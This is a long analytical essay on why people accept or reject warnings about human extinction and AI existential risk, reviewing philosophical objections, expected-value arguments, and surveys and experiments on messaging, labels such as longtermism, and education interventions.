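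A warning should be more credible when the speaker stands to lose by it. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Many of them would presumably be slowing their own field. The result also suggests that fear of blame has not silenced AI researchers, at least in surveys.

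The people most likely to speak publicly are those who feel surest of disaster or care least about their reputation. Schubert (2026), in *Distant disasters*, suggests that for people who think humanity may face imminent destruction, the urge to warn may be stronger than the desire to have been right. An expert who puts the risk at 5% has less reason to accept the embarrassment of raising the alarm. If many such experts stay quiet, the public will hear mostly from people who are nearly certain of disaster, and the subject will sound more like prophecy than the experts' opinions justify.

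## Reasoned objections and how to tell them from bias

A listener who sees a warning of extinction as one more prophecy isn't necessarily being unfair. People have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong. *Existential Risk I Don’t Get It*, an essay about AI, recalls that Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking gave similar warnings roughly ten years earlier, when deep learning was taking off. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that good forecasters start from the base rate, which is how often an event has happened before, and that the base rate of human extinction is zero.

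The usual reply to the objection that past predictions of extinction have all failed is that nobody would survive to record a correct one. Imagine 1,000 planets like ours on which people have a 50% chance of dying out this century, and another 1,000 on which the chance is 1%. About 500 of the dangerous planets and 990 of the safe ones would still have people at the end of the century. Historians on all of them would find that every prediction of extinction had failed, so they couldn't tell from the failures alone which kind of planet they live on. Their survival may be evidence that their planet is a safe one, because about two thirds of the planets with survivors are, but philosophers disagree about whether survivors can reason this way.

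The reply doesn't work for smaller catastrophes. In 1968 the American biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and billions of people lived to see that he was wrong. Failures like this are good reason to distrust people who confidently predict disaster. They are a much weaker reason to distrust someone who puts the risk at 6% a century, because that person also expects humanity to survive.

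The fact that humanity has never gone extinct doesn't settle the odds of extinction either. No one who buys life insurance has died before, but insurers can estimate the risk from deaths among similar people. Humanity has no similar cases to learn from, so Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, rely on statistical models, trends in technology and near-misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis. This evidence leaves reasonable people plenty of room to disagree about the odds.

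### Lives that never begin

Other listeners accept the odds but deny that extinction would harm the people who never get to live. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (2025) discusses a third child whom a parent could have had but never did. It is hard to say who has lost anything, since the child never existed. On a person-affecting view, the same is true of everyone who would have lived if humanity had not gone extinct. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people".

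In *What's wrong with human extinction*, Finneron-Burns (2017) considers four possible reasons why extinction would be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She accepts only the last two. Her approach is contractualist, which means roughly that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably object to any principle that allowed it. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) explain in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that she thinks people cannot have an interest in being brought into existence, so those who never exist have no objection to make.

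Person-affecting views face a well-known difficulty with people whose existence depends on our choices. If a government lets soil and water deteriorate, people will meet different partners and have children at different times. After a century or two, almost nobody alive would have existed under a better policy. As long as their lives are worth living, the bad policy has made none of them worse off, yet most people think it was wrong. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* adds that future lives could contain everything that makes our own valuable, such as joy, knowledge and loving relationships. But the opposite view, that every happy life that never begins is a loss, is also awkward, because it implies that a couple who decide against having a child have done something regrettable.

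Some philosophers think extinction would be bad for reasons other than the loss of future welfare. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction*, describes Johann Frick's view that humanity is valuable for its own sake, as great works of art are, and another view that extinction would betray past people who made sacrifices for their descendants. He objects that such views face a problem when future lives are bad. Suppose every future life would be slightly worse than no life at all, and imagine improving them one at a time until all are just worth living. If only welfare counts, survival becomes preferable once the good lives outweigh the bad. Someone who gives humanity extra value must either prefer survival a little earlier, while life is still bad on balance, or say that the extra value suddenly starts to count at some point, which seems arbitrary.

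Shulman and Thornley offer a reply that a person-affecting listener can accept, because it doesn't rely on the value of future generations. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. Using published estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the risk at 17% over a century and about 1.85% over a decade. An American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

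They propose a set of precautions, such as prototype vaccines and monitoring for new pathogens, that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. If these lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points, they would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. If each life is valued at $7 million, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, and benefits are discounted by 7% a year, the total benefit is $646 billion. About 80% of this, or $517 billion, would go to Americans alive today.

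The weak point is the estimate that the precautions would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds like ours and judging that the precautions would avert a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them, but nobody has measured this. If only people alive today count, the spending breaks even at a reduction of about 0.08 points. That leaves little margin, although the other assumptions are cautious and they think 0.5 points is more realistic. A listener who cares only about present people can therefore want far more spent on prevention and still deny that it comes before everything else.

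### Tiny chances of enormous gains

The claim that it does come before everything else usually depends on multiplying a small probability by a huge number of future lives. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, shows where this can lead. He imagines the philosopher Blaise Pascal meeting a mugger who has forgotten his gun. Pascal's wallet holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to him. The mugger claims to have magical powers and promises 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return for the wallet. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that he will deliver, so the expected gain is

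10^18 × 1/10^16 = 100 happy days.

In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, Pascal hands over his wallet because the mugger promises a reward so large that, even though it is unlikely, its expected value exceeds the wallet's. Pascal could object that bigger promises are less believable, but this works only if his doubt grows at least as fast as the promise. Otherwise, the mugger can always win by promising more.

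Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, replaces the mugger's magic with existential risk. A stranger in a pub says that a deadly plague is coming and that the brewery, which also makes vaccines, needs £2 to keep its electricity on. Pascal gives the plague a one in a billion chance and the rest of the story one in a million. If humanity could otherwise look forward to ten quadrillion lives, buying the stranger a £2 pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity is 99% likely to die out later anyway, but the pint still saves a tenth of a life in expectation, which is a lot for £2.

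A listener who would refuse to buy the pint may suspect a similar trick in arguments for preventing extinction. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks such a refusal can be rational. His *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) treats decision theory as a tool people can put aside when the values become huge.

Rejecting the mugger's reasoning also has unwelcome consequences. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for a slightly lower chance of 100, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and reduces the chance by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the chance is below one in 10^21 and the person dies that night. Anyone who wants to avoid this must at some point turn down a vastly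 larger prize because of a tiny extra risk, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. All three options look bad, so a listener who rejects the mugger's reasoning has not made an obvious mistake.

Pascal's mugging also describes many warnings poorly. *Big bang, low bar* argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. It adds that the objection from Pascal's mugging doesn't apply to AI, because experts' probabilities are far from tiny. That answers someone who ignores the danger altogether, but even if the risk is 6%, the chance that one person's donation prevents extinction could be closer to one in a billion. Shulman and Thornley's precautions need to work in only one case out of 1,000, so the mugging is a stronger objection to some appeals for individual sacrifice than to government programmes.

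### Can anyone steer the far future?

Even a large programme may have no predictable effect a thousand years from now. Tarsney notes in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that experts often predict politics and economics poorly and that forecasts get worse over longer periods. In his talk *Can we predictably improve the far future*, he asks the audience to imagine what an educated person in the sixteenth century might have predicted about 2019.

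Extinction is a partial exception. A sixteenth-century reformer could hardly have known which laws would last, but anyone could have known that if humanity died out in 1600, it would still be extinct in 2019. Preventing extinction doesn't require forecasting what later people will do, but it has a lasting effect only if they don't soon die out for some other reason.

The value of reducing extinction risk this century depends heavily on the dangers that come later. As calculated earlier, cutting the chance of extinction this century by one in ten thousand saves 800,000 present lives in expectation. If humanity's future holds 10^16 lives, the same cut saves another trillion. But that assumes humanity will last a billion years if it survives this century. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that humanity would have to keep the risk below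 about two in a million per century to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long.

If the risk instead stays at 6% in every century, humanity can expect about 16 more centuries after this one (0.94/0.06). With eight billion people alive at a time and lives of 100 years, the cut would then save about 12.5 million future lives, 80,000 times fewer than a trillion.

Thorstad makes similar corrections to a published estimate of the value of biosecurity. In one of the estimate's models, spending $250 billion added years of life at a cost of between $31 and $1,600 each. If the total risk is 20% a century and the spending protects only the present century, the cost rises to between $60,000 and $3.1 million. The best global health charities can add a year of life for about $100.

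The best reply is that the risk may not stay high. Some longtermists believe humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which the risk will drop to a permanently low level. If they are right, the enormous figures hold after all. But this is a forecast about distant centuries, and Tarsney gives us reason to distrust such forecasts.

According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, Tarsney's test compares spending $1 million on public health in the developing world, which he credits with 10,000 extra years of healthy life, with spending it on research to prevent pandemics. He concludes that pandemic research, the longtermist choice, does well for someone who simply maximises expected value, but that on some plausible assumptions it wins only because of minuscule chances of astronomical payoffs.

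### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics of warnings about AI often object to the talk itself. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the British House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the existential-risk narrative an ideological distraction from surveillance capitalism.

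Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk from AI makes people care less about its present harms. They ran three preregistered experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people from Prolific. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

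The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks a change that could be due to chance after correcting for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
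| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

If the existential headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the lower three rows should show decreases. Only one figure fell, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third study did not find the same drop. People also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

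This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make individuals indifferent to present harms. It is weaker evidence about institutions, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A survey respondent can rate two dangers highly without having to choose between them, but a research budget or a parliamentary session has limited room. Researchers could test whether talk about extinction distracts institutions by tracking grants, news coverage and legislation before and after a surge of it. *Big bang, low bar* replies that governments need to regulate both kinds of risk anyway and would do so more efficiently together. Proof of distraction would be a reason to talk about extinction less or differently, but it would not make extinction less likely.

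### What objectors say in their own words

Members of the public usually give simpler reasons than philosophers do. Rethink Priorities recruited 1,101 Americans in 2023 and sorted the written explanations of the 342 who disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. The most common reason, which 36% gave, was that other problems mattered more. Many disliked the statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and many mentioned climate change. Younger people gave this reason more often than older ones (43.3% versus 27.8%).

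Another 21.6% said AI was not a threat yet. One of them remembered writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". Only 2.9% brought up science fiction, fewer than the 8.8% who mentioned AI's benefits.

"Not yet" is a weak reason on its own, because some dangers take a long time to prepare for. But people who gave it may have assumed there would be time to respond later, which is a factual belief that evidence could change. None of the themes resembles the person-affecting view or Pascal's mugging, perhaps because the statement doesn't mention future generations or tiny probabilities. Rethink Priorities also warns that people may invent reasons afterwards for a reaction that had other causes, so a sensible explanation doesn't rule out bias.

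### When a reaction counts as a bias

In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), Davies and Roy-Stang use a definition of cognitive bias as a reliable distortion of some aspect of objective reality. This works for beliefs about how many people die of diabetes, but no measurement shows how much an unborn person matters. For a moral reaction, the standard has to be one that the person accepts. Three questions can help to show whether someone falls short of it:

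- Does the reaction change with details that the person considers irrelevant?
- Does the person disown it after thinking it over?
- Does it contradict the person's other judgements?

A change in people's answers when a question is asked differently may not be enough to show bias. People's discount rates for future lives change with the format of the question, which suggests that many have no settled rate but doesn't show which answer is wrong. Reminding people of the long-term consequences changed many of their answers about extinction and near-extinction, but those consequences are relevant to the question.

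A listener might dismiss a measure that would save 800,000 lives in expectation as too small to matter because eight billion lives are at stake. Most of the students in Fetherstonhaugh's experiment reacted in much the same way to medical treatments, requiring a treatment to save more lives if the disease was deadlier. Once they compared the treatments directly, most favoured the ones that saved more people, even though these fell far short of the minimums they had typically set.

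This reaction meets all three tests. It depended on how many other people would die anyway, most students abandoned it when they saw the options together, and their two sets of answers conflict. The evidence is imperfect because the emphasis changed between the two tasks. The reaction may also be a considered view for the few students who still ranked the treatments by the share of victims saved.

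The belief that people who never exist lose nothing is much less likely to be a bias. In the survey about million-year civilisations, many respondents were indifferent to extra happy lives right after reading an argument for them. Some philosophers have held such person-affecting views through decades of criticism. These views conflict with some common judgements, such as that it is wrong to leave a ruined planet to people who would not otherwise have existed. But the rival views have conflicts of their own, which suggests that the problem is hard rather than that one side is biased. Person-affecting views may still be false, and a particular listener may be using one as an excuse, for example if they worry about nuclear waste in 10,000 years' time but say that people who don't exist yet can't matter.

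### Biases that make doom seem likelier

People who believe the warnings should face the same tests, because several biases can make a danger look larger than it is. One is the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a detailed story more likely than a simpler one that it includes. Forecasters who were asked about an invasion of Poland made this error. A story about the end of the world may have six steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the one before. Every step sounds likely, but the whole story has only a 26% chance of coming true.

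Writing down the steps behind an estimate helps because critics can then challenge a specific number. Shulman and Thornley report that Toby Ord reached his 10% estimate for AI by multiplying together a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance that it then leads to an existential catastrophe. Critics can also misuse this method by splitting a claim into many doubtful steps or ignoring other routes to the same disaster.

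Fiction can also raise fear. Davies and Roy-Stang suggest that someone who has just watched a film about killer robots may think AI more dangerous, while a film that shows AI in a good light may have the opposite effect. They expect repeated headlines to influence people too, because people tend to believe claims they have often heard. They base these predictions on general research, not on experiments about AI. A researcher interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that books on superintelligence contain "wonderful stories", which makes the subject easy to talk about but doesn't show that it is the greatest risk.

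Selection may matter more than either, because people who find the arguments convincing are more likely to make a career of studying them. Suppose 100 people examine the evidence, and half conclude that the risk is 1% and half that it is 20%. If a tenth of the first group and half of the second go into the field, 25 of its 30 specialists will give the higher figure, even though the original 100 were evenly split. Audiences select themselves too. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the Harvard audience's median estimate rose from 50% to 70% during the event, and 96% of those who answered afterwards agreed that the risk should be a global priority. Good arguments may have caused the rise, but an audience that was already worried is a poor guide to how the public would respond. Selection also affects optimists, since people who think AI is harmless are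 presumably more willing to build it.

### Using bias to dismiss critics

Someone who knows the names of enough biases can explain away any opinion. Davies and Roy-Stang note that researchers have identified more than 200 biases but have no agreed system for sorting them. The availability heuristic alone can account for both high and low estimates of the risk.

Both sides of the debate about AI offer explanations for why their opponents believe what they do. *Why They Disagree* (2025) catalogues arguments about AI risk. Some blame complacency and denial for delaying work on safety. Others trace the fear of AI to fiction, something like religious belief, or men's anxiety about their status. Each explanation may be true of some people, but none shows whether AI is dangerous.

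Learning about biases doesn't necessarily make people better at spotting their own. Davies and Roy-Stang report that people underestimate how much repetition affects beliefs, especially their own. A person who knows the research may therefore look for bias mainly in opponents and treat each new objection as more evidence of it. In his chapter on biases, Yudkowsky warns readers to address a critic's factual errors before diagnosing the critic's psychology.

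Attributing an objection to bias can also stop people from finding their own mistakes. A longtermist who put Thorstad's objection down to scope insensitivity would have no reason to check the arithmetic. They might go on claiming that a measure would save a trillion lives when, if the risk stays at 6% a century, it would save about 13 million.

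## How wording and teaching change the response

People who still want others to take extinction seriously after considering these objections have to decide what to call the subject. Some use "longtermism" and some use "existential risk". Others prefer "global catastrophic risk", which also covers disasters most of humanity would survive, or name only particular dangers such as pandemics. They have argued about this for years, mostly without evidence of how the public reacts to each name.

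### What people think of the labels

In November 2024, Rethink Priorities published three pilot studies of these names. In one, about 2,100 American adults rated how much they liked various fields, movements and ideas on a seven-point scale. About a third saw only the names, a third only descriptions, and a third both. The table shows the most relevant descriptions.

| Name | Description |
|---|---|
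| Longtermism | the view that "positively influencing the long-term future", perhaps hundreds or thousands of years ahead, is "a key moral priority of our time" |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | a field that works to prevent disasters that could endanger civilisation, with examples such as asteroid strikes, pandemics, nuclear war and dangerous new technology |
| Existential risk reduction | the same description as for global catastrophic risk reduction |
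| Existential security | a field that works against the same dangers, except asteroids, so that the risk to humanity's "existence and flourishing" stays very low |

Longtermism did poorly whether respondents saw its name, its description or both. More respondents chose it as their least favourite than any other item, and fewer chose it as their favourite. Global catastrophic risk reduction did fairly well in all three forms. Adding a description raised the scores of nearly all the other names, but not longtermism's. Most names scored lower alone mainly because more people gave a neutral answer, perhaps because they were unsure what the name meant.

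In another of the studies, about 1,200 British adults rated seven items, each with a name and a description. AI safety averaged 6.00 out of 7, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, effective giving (using evidence to choose charities) 5.65 and longtermism 4.75. Longtermism was rated lowest of the seven, but its average was above the scale's midpoint of 4, so people still leaned slightly towards liking it. Rethink Priorities estimates that 78% of people would rate AI safety above longtermism. Because everyone rated all seven items, each rating was partly a comparison, and someone who came across longtermism by itself might judge it differently.

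These results don't show that renaming longtermism would make it more popular. In a framing effect, responses change because the wording changes while the substance stays the same, but here the substance differs too. Longtermism is a claim about what matters most, while global catastrophic risk reduction is practical work against dangers that could kill the respondent. Someone with a person-affecting view can consistently welcome the work and reject the claim. The description of longtermism also did badly when it left out the word, so the word can't be the whole problem. The mention of thousands of years may have put people off, or they may have preferred a list of concrete dangers to an abstract principle.

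One comparison in the study changed only the wording. People who saw names with descriptions got either "existential risk reduction" or "global catastrophic risk reduction" at random, with the same description. Rethink Priorities does not mention a difference between the two in its conclusions, but it warns that its samples could reliably detect only fairly large differences, so "existential" might still be a slightly worse word than "global catastrophic".

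In the remaining study, about 1,400 Americans rated how much they liked movements that direct resources to various causes. Each person read either a moderate or a more controversial description of each cause. The moderate description of pandemic work was about strengthening health systems, while the controversial one mentioned man-made diseases "which could threaten the destruction of humanity". Controversial descriptions were generally less popular, but people liked both versions of pandemic work about equally. This may be because the warning no longer sounded alarmist after COVID-19.

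Such results are hard to predict. Rethink Priorities set up six prediction markets, in which people bet on which of two items the public had preferred, and the odds favoured the wrong item in four. For example, bettors expected the British to like effective giving more than AI safety. Rethink Priorities plans larger studies, including tests of whether realistic advertisements lead people to sign up for a mailing list.

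The forum post *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift* reports that the funder Open Philanthropy renamed its longtermist community-building team after global catastrophic risks (GCRs). The post suggests that public relations drove the change, and that the new name will probably bring in more people but may lose something, such as clarity about priorities. Someone who thinks extinction is thousands of times worse than near-extinction would divide a budget very differently from someone who thinks it only slightly worse, but "global catastrophic risk" covers both outcomes.

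### Which warnings about AI move people

People can like a field of work without doing anything about it. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues had 1,063 Americans compare messages about AI to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative.

Respondents compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, and each question asked them to pick the most and least compelling of four messages chosen at random. A message's score goes up when people pick it as the most compelling and down when they pick it as the least compelling, so a score of zero means they did both about equally often.

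Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Inequality, mental health and existential risk all scored below zero, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, but came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public, but their test doesn't support this. Every question forced respondents to reject one message, so some theme had to come last even if all 18 messages would have moved people to act. There was also no control group that saw no message, so the test can't show whether the extinction messages had a small effect, no effect or a harmful one. Frightening messages about other dangers usually persuade people a little, so there is no particular reason to assume harm.

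The results for weapons of mass destruction also suggest that people don't reject a message just because it involves mass death. They may respond better to a danger they can picture. But with only three messages per theme, one bad message can make a whole theme look weak. The mental health theme averaged below zero, but it would have averaged zero without a message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality.

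Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI. The others work for the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They therefore have a professional interest in the kind of campaign they recommend, though they also take extinction seriously. They hope anger about jobs and children will lead to safety tests and independent audits that also protect against catastrophe, but admit it might lead only to age limits on chatbots. In their focus groups, people worried about their jobs rarely saw the problem as political and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A high score for jobs may therefore overstate how much political action the theme would produce.

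The low ranking of existential risk does not necessarily contradict the British study, in which AI safety was one of the two best-liked items. People can approve of a field without feeling moved to do anything for it, just as most people approve of road safety and never write to a politician about it. AI safety is also a broad phrase, and a parent who worries about chatbots can support it without thinking about extinction. In addition, the British respondents could give every item a high rating, while the Americans had to choose.

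### Danger to the living or duty to the unborn

A longer-running disagreement is about which reason to give people. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022), the American blogger Scott Alexander argues for starting with the danger to the listener. He points out that AI with the wrong goals might kill anyone under about 50, along with everyone they know. Yet many discussions begin by asking people to care about their descendants in the year 30,000 as much as themselves. Alexander thinks this is an unnecessary obstacle, since most projects against pandemics and nuclear war aim to prevent disasters in the next 10 to 30 years.

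The philosopher William MacAskill, whose book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) made longtermism widely known, replied that different people need different messages. He said small changes in wording can matter a great deal, as with "We care about future generations" and "We care about the unborn". He also cited earlier tests by Rethink Priorities in which the educated public responded about equally well to longtermism and existential risk, and less well to AI risk. Another participant objected that two of the three most successful messages in those tests stressed risk much more than the long term. The 2024 pilots support Alexander's view on popularity, because people liked AI safety and global catastrophic risk reduction far more than longtermism.

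MacAskill is also nervous about campaigns that promote something other than what their organisers fundamentally care about, however popular the message is. People who care only about the next few decades may currently want the same projects as longtermists, but he thinks this agreement is fragile and could end as more money goes into the field.

In another reply, the forecaster Eli Lifland roughly estimated that if future people don't count, work on existential risk does about as much good per dollar as work on global health or animal welfare. On that estimate, the danger to people alive today is a good reason to spend money on prevention but doesn't make prevention the top priority.

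An example shows how Alexander and Lifland can both be right. Suppose a $100 billion programme would cut the chance of extinction this century by one in ten thousand. Assume that extinction would take 40 years of life from each person now alive, and that future people would live for 100 years. For the last row, assume also that the risk stays at 6% in every later century, so that the cut saves about 12.5 million future lives, as calculated earlier.

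| Whose lives count | Lives saved in expectation | Cost per life | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million Americans alive today | 34,000 | $2.9 million | about $74,000 |
| 8 billion people alive today | 800,000 | $125,000 | about $3,100 |
| People alive today and future people | 13.3 million | about $7,500 | about $78 |

The United States could justify funding the whole programme for the benefit of its living citizens, without mentioning the distant future, if it valued each life at the $10 million American regulators use. But a donor who counts only people alive today would do about 31 times as much good by giving to the best global health charities, which cost about $100 per year of life saved. If the donor counts future people fully, the programme becomes slightly better than those charities.

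This estimate depends on the assumed risk reduction of one in ten thousand. If the programme achieved only a tenth of that, it would cost $29 million for each American life saved and fail the regulators' test. The estimate is also of little use to a frightened person deciding what to do. Someone whose career cut the risk by one in a million would save 8,000 living people in expectation but lower their own chance of dying by only one in a million, so fear for oneself is a much better reason to vote for prevention than to devote a career to it.

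People sometimes respond well to appeals to future generations. ICPSR's *Protect future generations, a more effective approach to environmental messaging* (2025) describes an analysis of 13 studies with more than 160,000 participants in the United States and Europe. The analysis recommends that environmental campaigns emphasise responsibility to future generations, because climate change is often politically divisive. Bialobrzeska, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2025) found that people in six European countries accepted a responsibility to protect future generations more readily than one to reduce climate change.

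This may be partly because protecting future generations sounds good and commits nobody to a particular policy. The phrase also brings children and grandchildren to mind, while the description of longtermism mentioned thousands of years. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship and increasing the temporal scope* that campaigns should stress near-term benefits when addressing the roughly 80% of people whose concern fades with distance in time. They did not test this advice, but it is similar to Alexander's.

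### Teaching the case for the far future

Campaigners could also try to change what people care about. *Longtermist Education Interventions Increase Concern for and Action to Protect Future Generations* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024) reports three experiments that tested this on a total of 2,846 Americans. Some participants read four pages of MacAskill's book, and others watched ten minutes of one of his lectures. In the second experiment, the readers also wrote a short reflection. The comparison groups filled in a personality questionnaire in the first two experiments and watched a philosophy lecture on another subject in the third.

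The table shows how far each kind of teaching moved people compared with those groups, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a difference that could be due to chance.

| What people were asked for | Book | Lecture |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with longtermism, first experiment | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Agreement with longtermism, second experiment | 0.09* | 0.21 |
| Agreement with longtermism, third experiment | – | 0.23 |
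| Support for laws to protect future people, first experiment | 0.06* | 0.30 |
| Donation to a longtermist fund, second experiment | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Work to raise money for the fund, third experiment | – | about 0* |

The lecture had more reliable effects than the book, and they were small to moderate. An effect of 0.21 means about 58% of the people who saw the lecture agreed with longtermism more than the average person in the comparison group. The lecture clearly increased support for laws to protect people living 1,000 or more years from now, but not for laws to protect people 100 years from now.

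The donation choices were real, but they cost participants very little. One participant, chosen at random, would receive $10, and everyone said in advance how much of it they would give away if they won. With 969 participants, promising $5 cost about half a cent on average. Participants had also heard ten minutes of argument for helping the future, so they could probably guess what the researchers hoped for, much like those who read the reminder about long-term consequences in the extinction study.

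In the more demanding work task, participants could search pages of 40 to 200 numbers for those with an odd first digit and an even second digit, and each page they completed earned the fund 10 to 30 cents. Both groups were willing to do about 3.4 of the 15 pages. People who agreed more with longtermism did more pages, so Syropoulos and colleagues report an indirect effect, in which the lecture raised agreement and agreement raised effort.

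But people who already cared about the future may have worked harder for other reasons, such as being generous in general. Even if agreement itself makes people work harder, the lecture changed agreement so little that one would expect only about 0.2 extra pages. The experiment was too small to distinguish an effect that small from none.

### Broken glass and an imaginary committee

Other exercises ask people to take part instead of just listening. Researchers have most often tested the hiking trail exercise described earlier. Participants imagine clearing broken glass from the trail, then read that future people matter. Participants also consider whether it makes a difference if the glass hurts a child in a week, a decade or a century, and write about what they can do for future people.

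Law and colleagues used a version of this exercise with about 1,000 Americans, who then sorted the next 50 generations into circles of moral concern. They report that concern reached 250 years ahead without the exercise and 1,000 years with it. The effects were between 0.33 and 0.39 standard deviations, which is less dramatic than the difference in years might suggest.

The jump from 250 to 1,000 years probably comes from how the researchers defined the limit of concern. They seem to have used the generation at which a group's average rating falls below 1 on a scale from 0 to 3. Average concern declines slowly over many generations, so a small rise in the ratings can move that point by centuries. Measured by where each person's own concern ended, the effect was 0.39 standard deviations. If answers varied as widely as in the earlier survey of Americans' concern for future generations, that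 is about eight generations, or 200 years.

Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025), in *Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion*, tested the glass exercise with 8,775 people in six countries. Two of their studies were American, and the third had 5,605 participants in Argentina, Australia, Britain, the Philippines and South Africa. The American studies also included an exercise in which people imagined leading a government committee for future generations and wrote a speech about its goals.

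The researchers measured the results in three ways. Participants rated their agreement with statements about protecting people who will live between 1,000 and a million years from now. In the first American study, they also placed family, strangers, animals, people from different centuries and others in circles of moral concern. In the other two studies, they divided 100 points of moral concern among similar groups, so giving points to future generations left fewer for the rest. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

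| Measure | Study | Glass exercise | Committee exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with statements | First American study | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Agreement with statements | Second American study | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Agreement with statements | Five other countries | 0.28 | – |
| Circles of concern | First American study | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Share of 100 points | Second American study | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Share of 100 points | Five other countries | 0.11 | – |

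The effect was much smaller when people had to weigh future generations against other priorities. In the five countries outside the United States, the glass exercise raised agreement from about 70 to 76 on a 100-point scale. When people had to divide 100 points, the amount they gave to future generations rose only from about 10 to 11. This second increase was statistically significant in three of the five countries.

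Most of the points that participants moved to future generations came out of the share for family and friends. In the second American study, that share fell from 65.9 points to 62.8 after the glass exercise and to 61.4 after the committee exercise. The researchers detected no loss for strangers or people in need, which is some evidence against the fear that longtermism draws concern away from people who need help today.

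The evidence for the committee exercise has a serious weakness. In the first American study, 439 people finished the exercise, compared with 578 in the group that did no exercise. The researchers had planned for groups of equal size and think more people gave up on the speech. If those who gave up cared less about the future than the rest, the people who stayed would look more concerned even if the exercise had no effect. In the extreme case where only the least concerned gave up, this alone would produce a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, more than the study found.

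Far fewer people quit the glass exercise. In the five-country study, the group that did it was about 7% smaller than the comparison group. By the same rough calculation, this could create a difference of at most 0.14, which is too little to explain the 0.28 effect on agreement but enough to explain the 0.11 effect on the division of points. The true bias is probably smaller, since people also quit because they are bored or busy.

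The results of the glass exercise are harder to interpret because the comparison group had nothing to read or write. Participants who did the exercise read that people have a moral responsibility to protect future people, then answered questions about much the same thing. Some may have repeated what they had just read. Law and colleagues acknowledge that people may have given answers they thought would look good. They reply that similar exercises have increased donations, but the donation experiment described above cost people almost nothing.

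These exercises seem to have worked better than the lesson in expected value, which did not change how people weighed extinction against other problems. But they measured agreement that future people matter, which is easier to change. Someone can agree with that and still rank extinction sixth out of eight issues, and none of the exercises had people rank it against healthcare or poverty.

Nobody knows how long the effects last, because the researchers measured all of them in the same session as the teaching. Syropoulos (2025), in *We asked over 8,700 people in 6 countries*, suggests using such exercises in schools and public campaigns, and plans to test whether they have lasting effects on attitudes and behaviour. Such a test would need about 400 people in each group to return after a month to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. If half the participants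 dropped out, it would have to start with about 1,600 in total.
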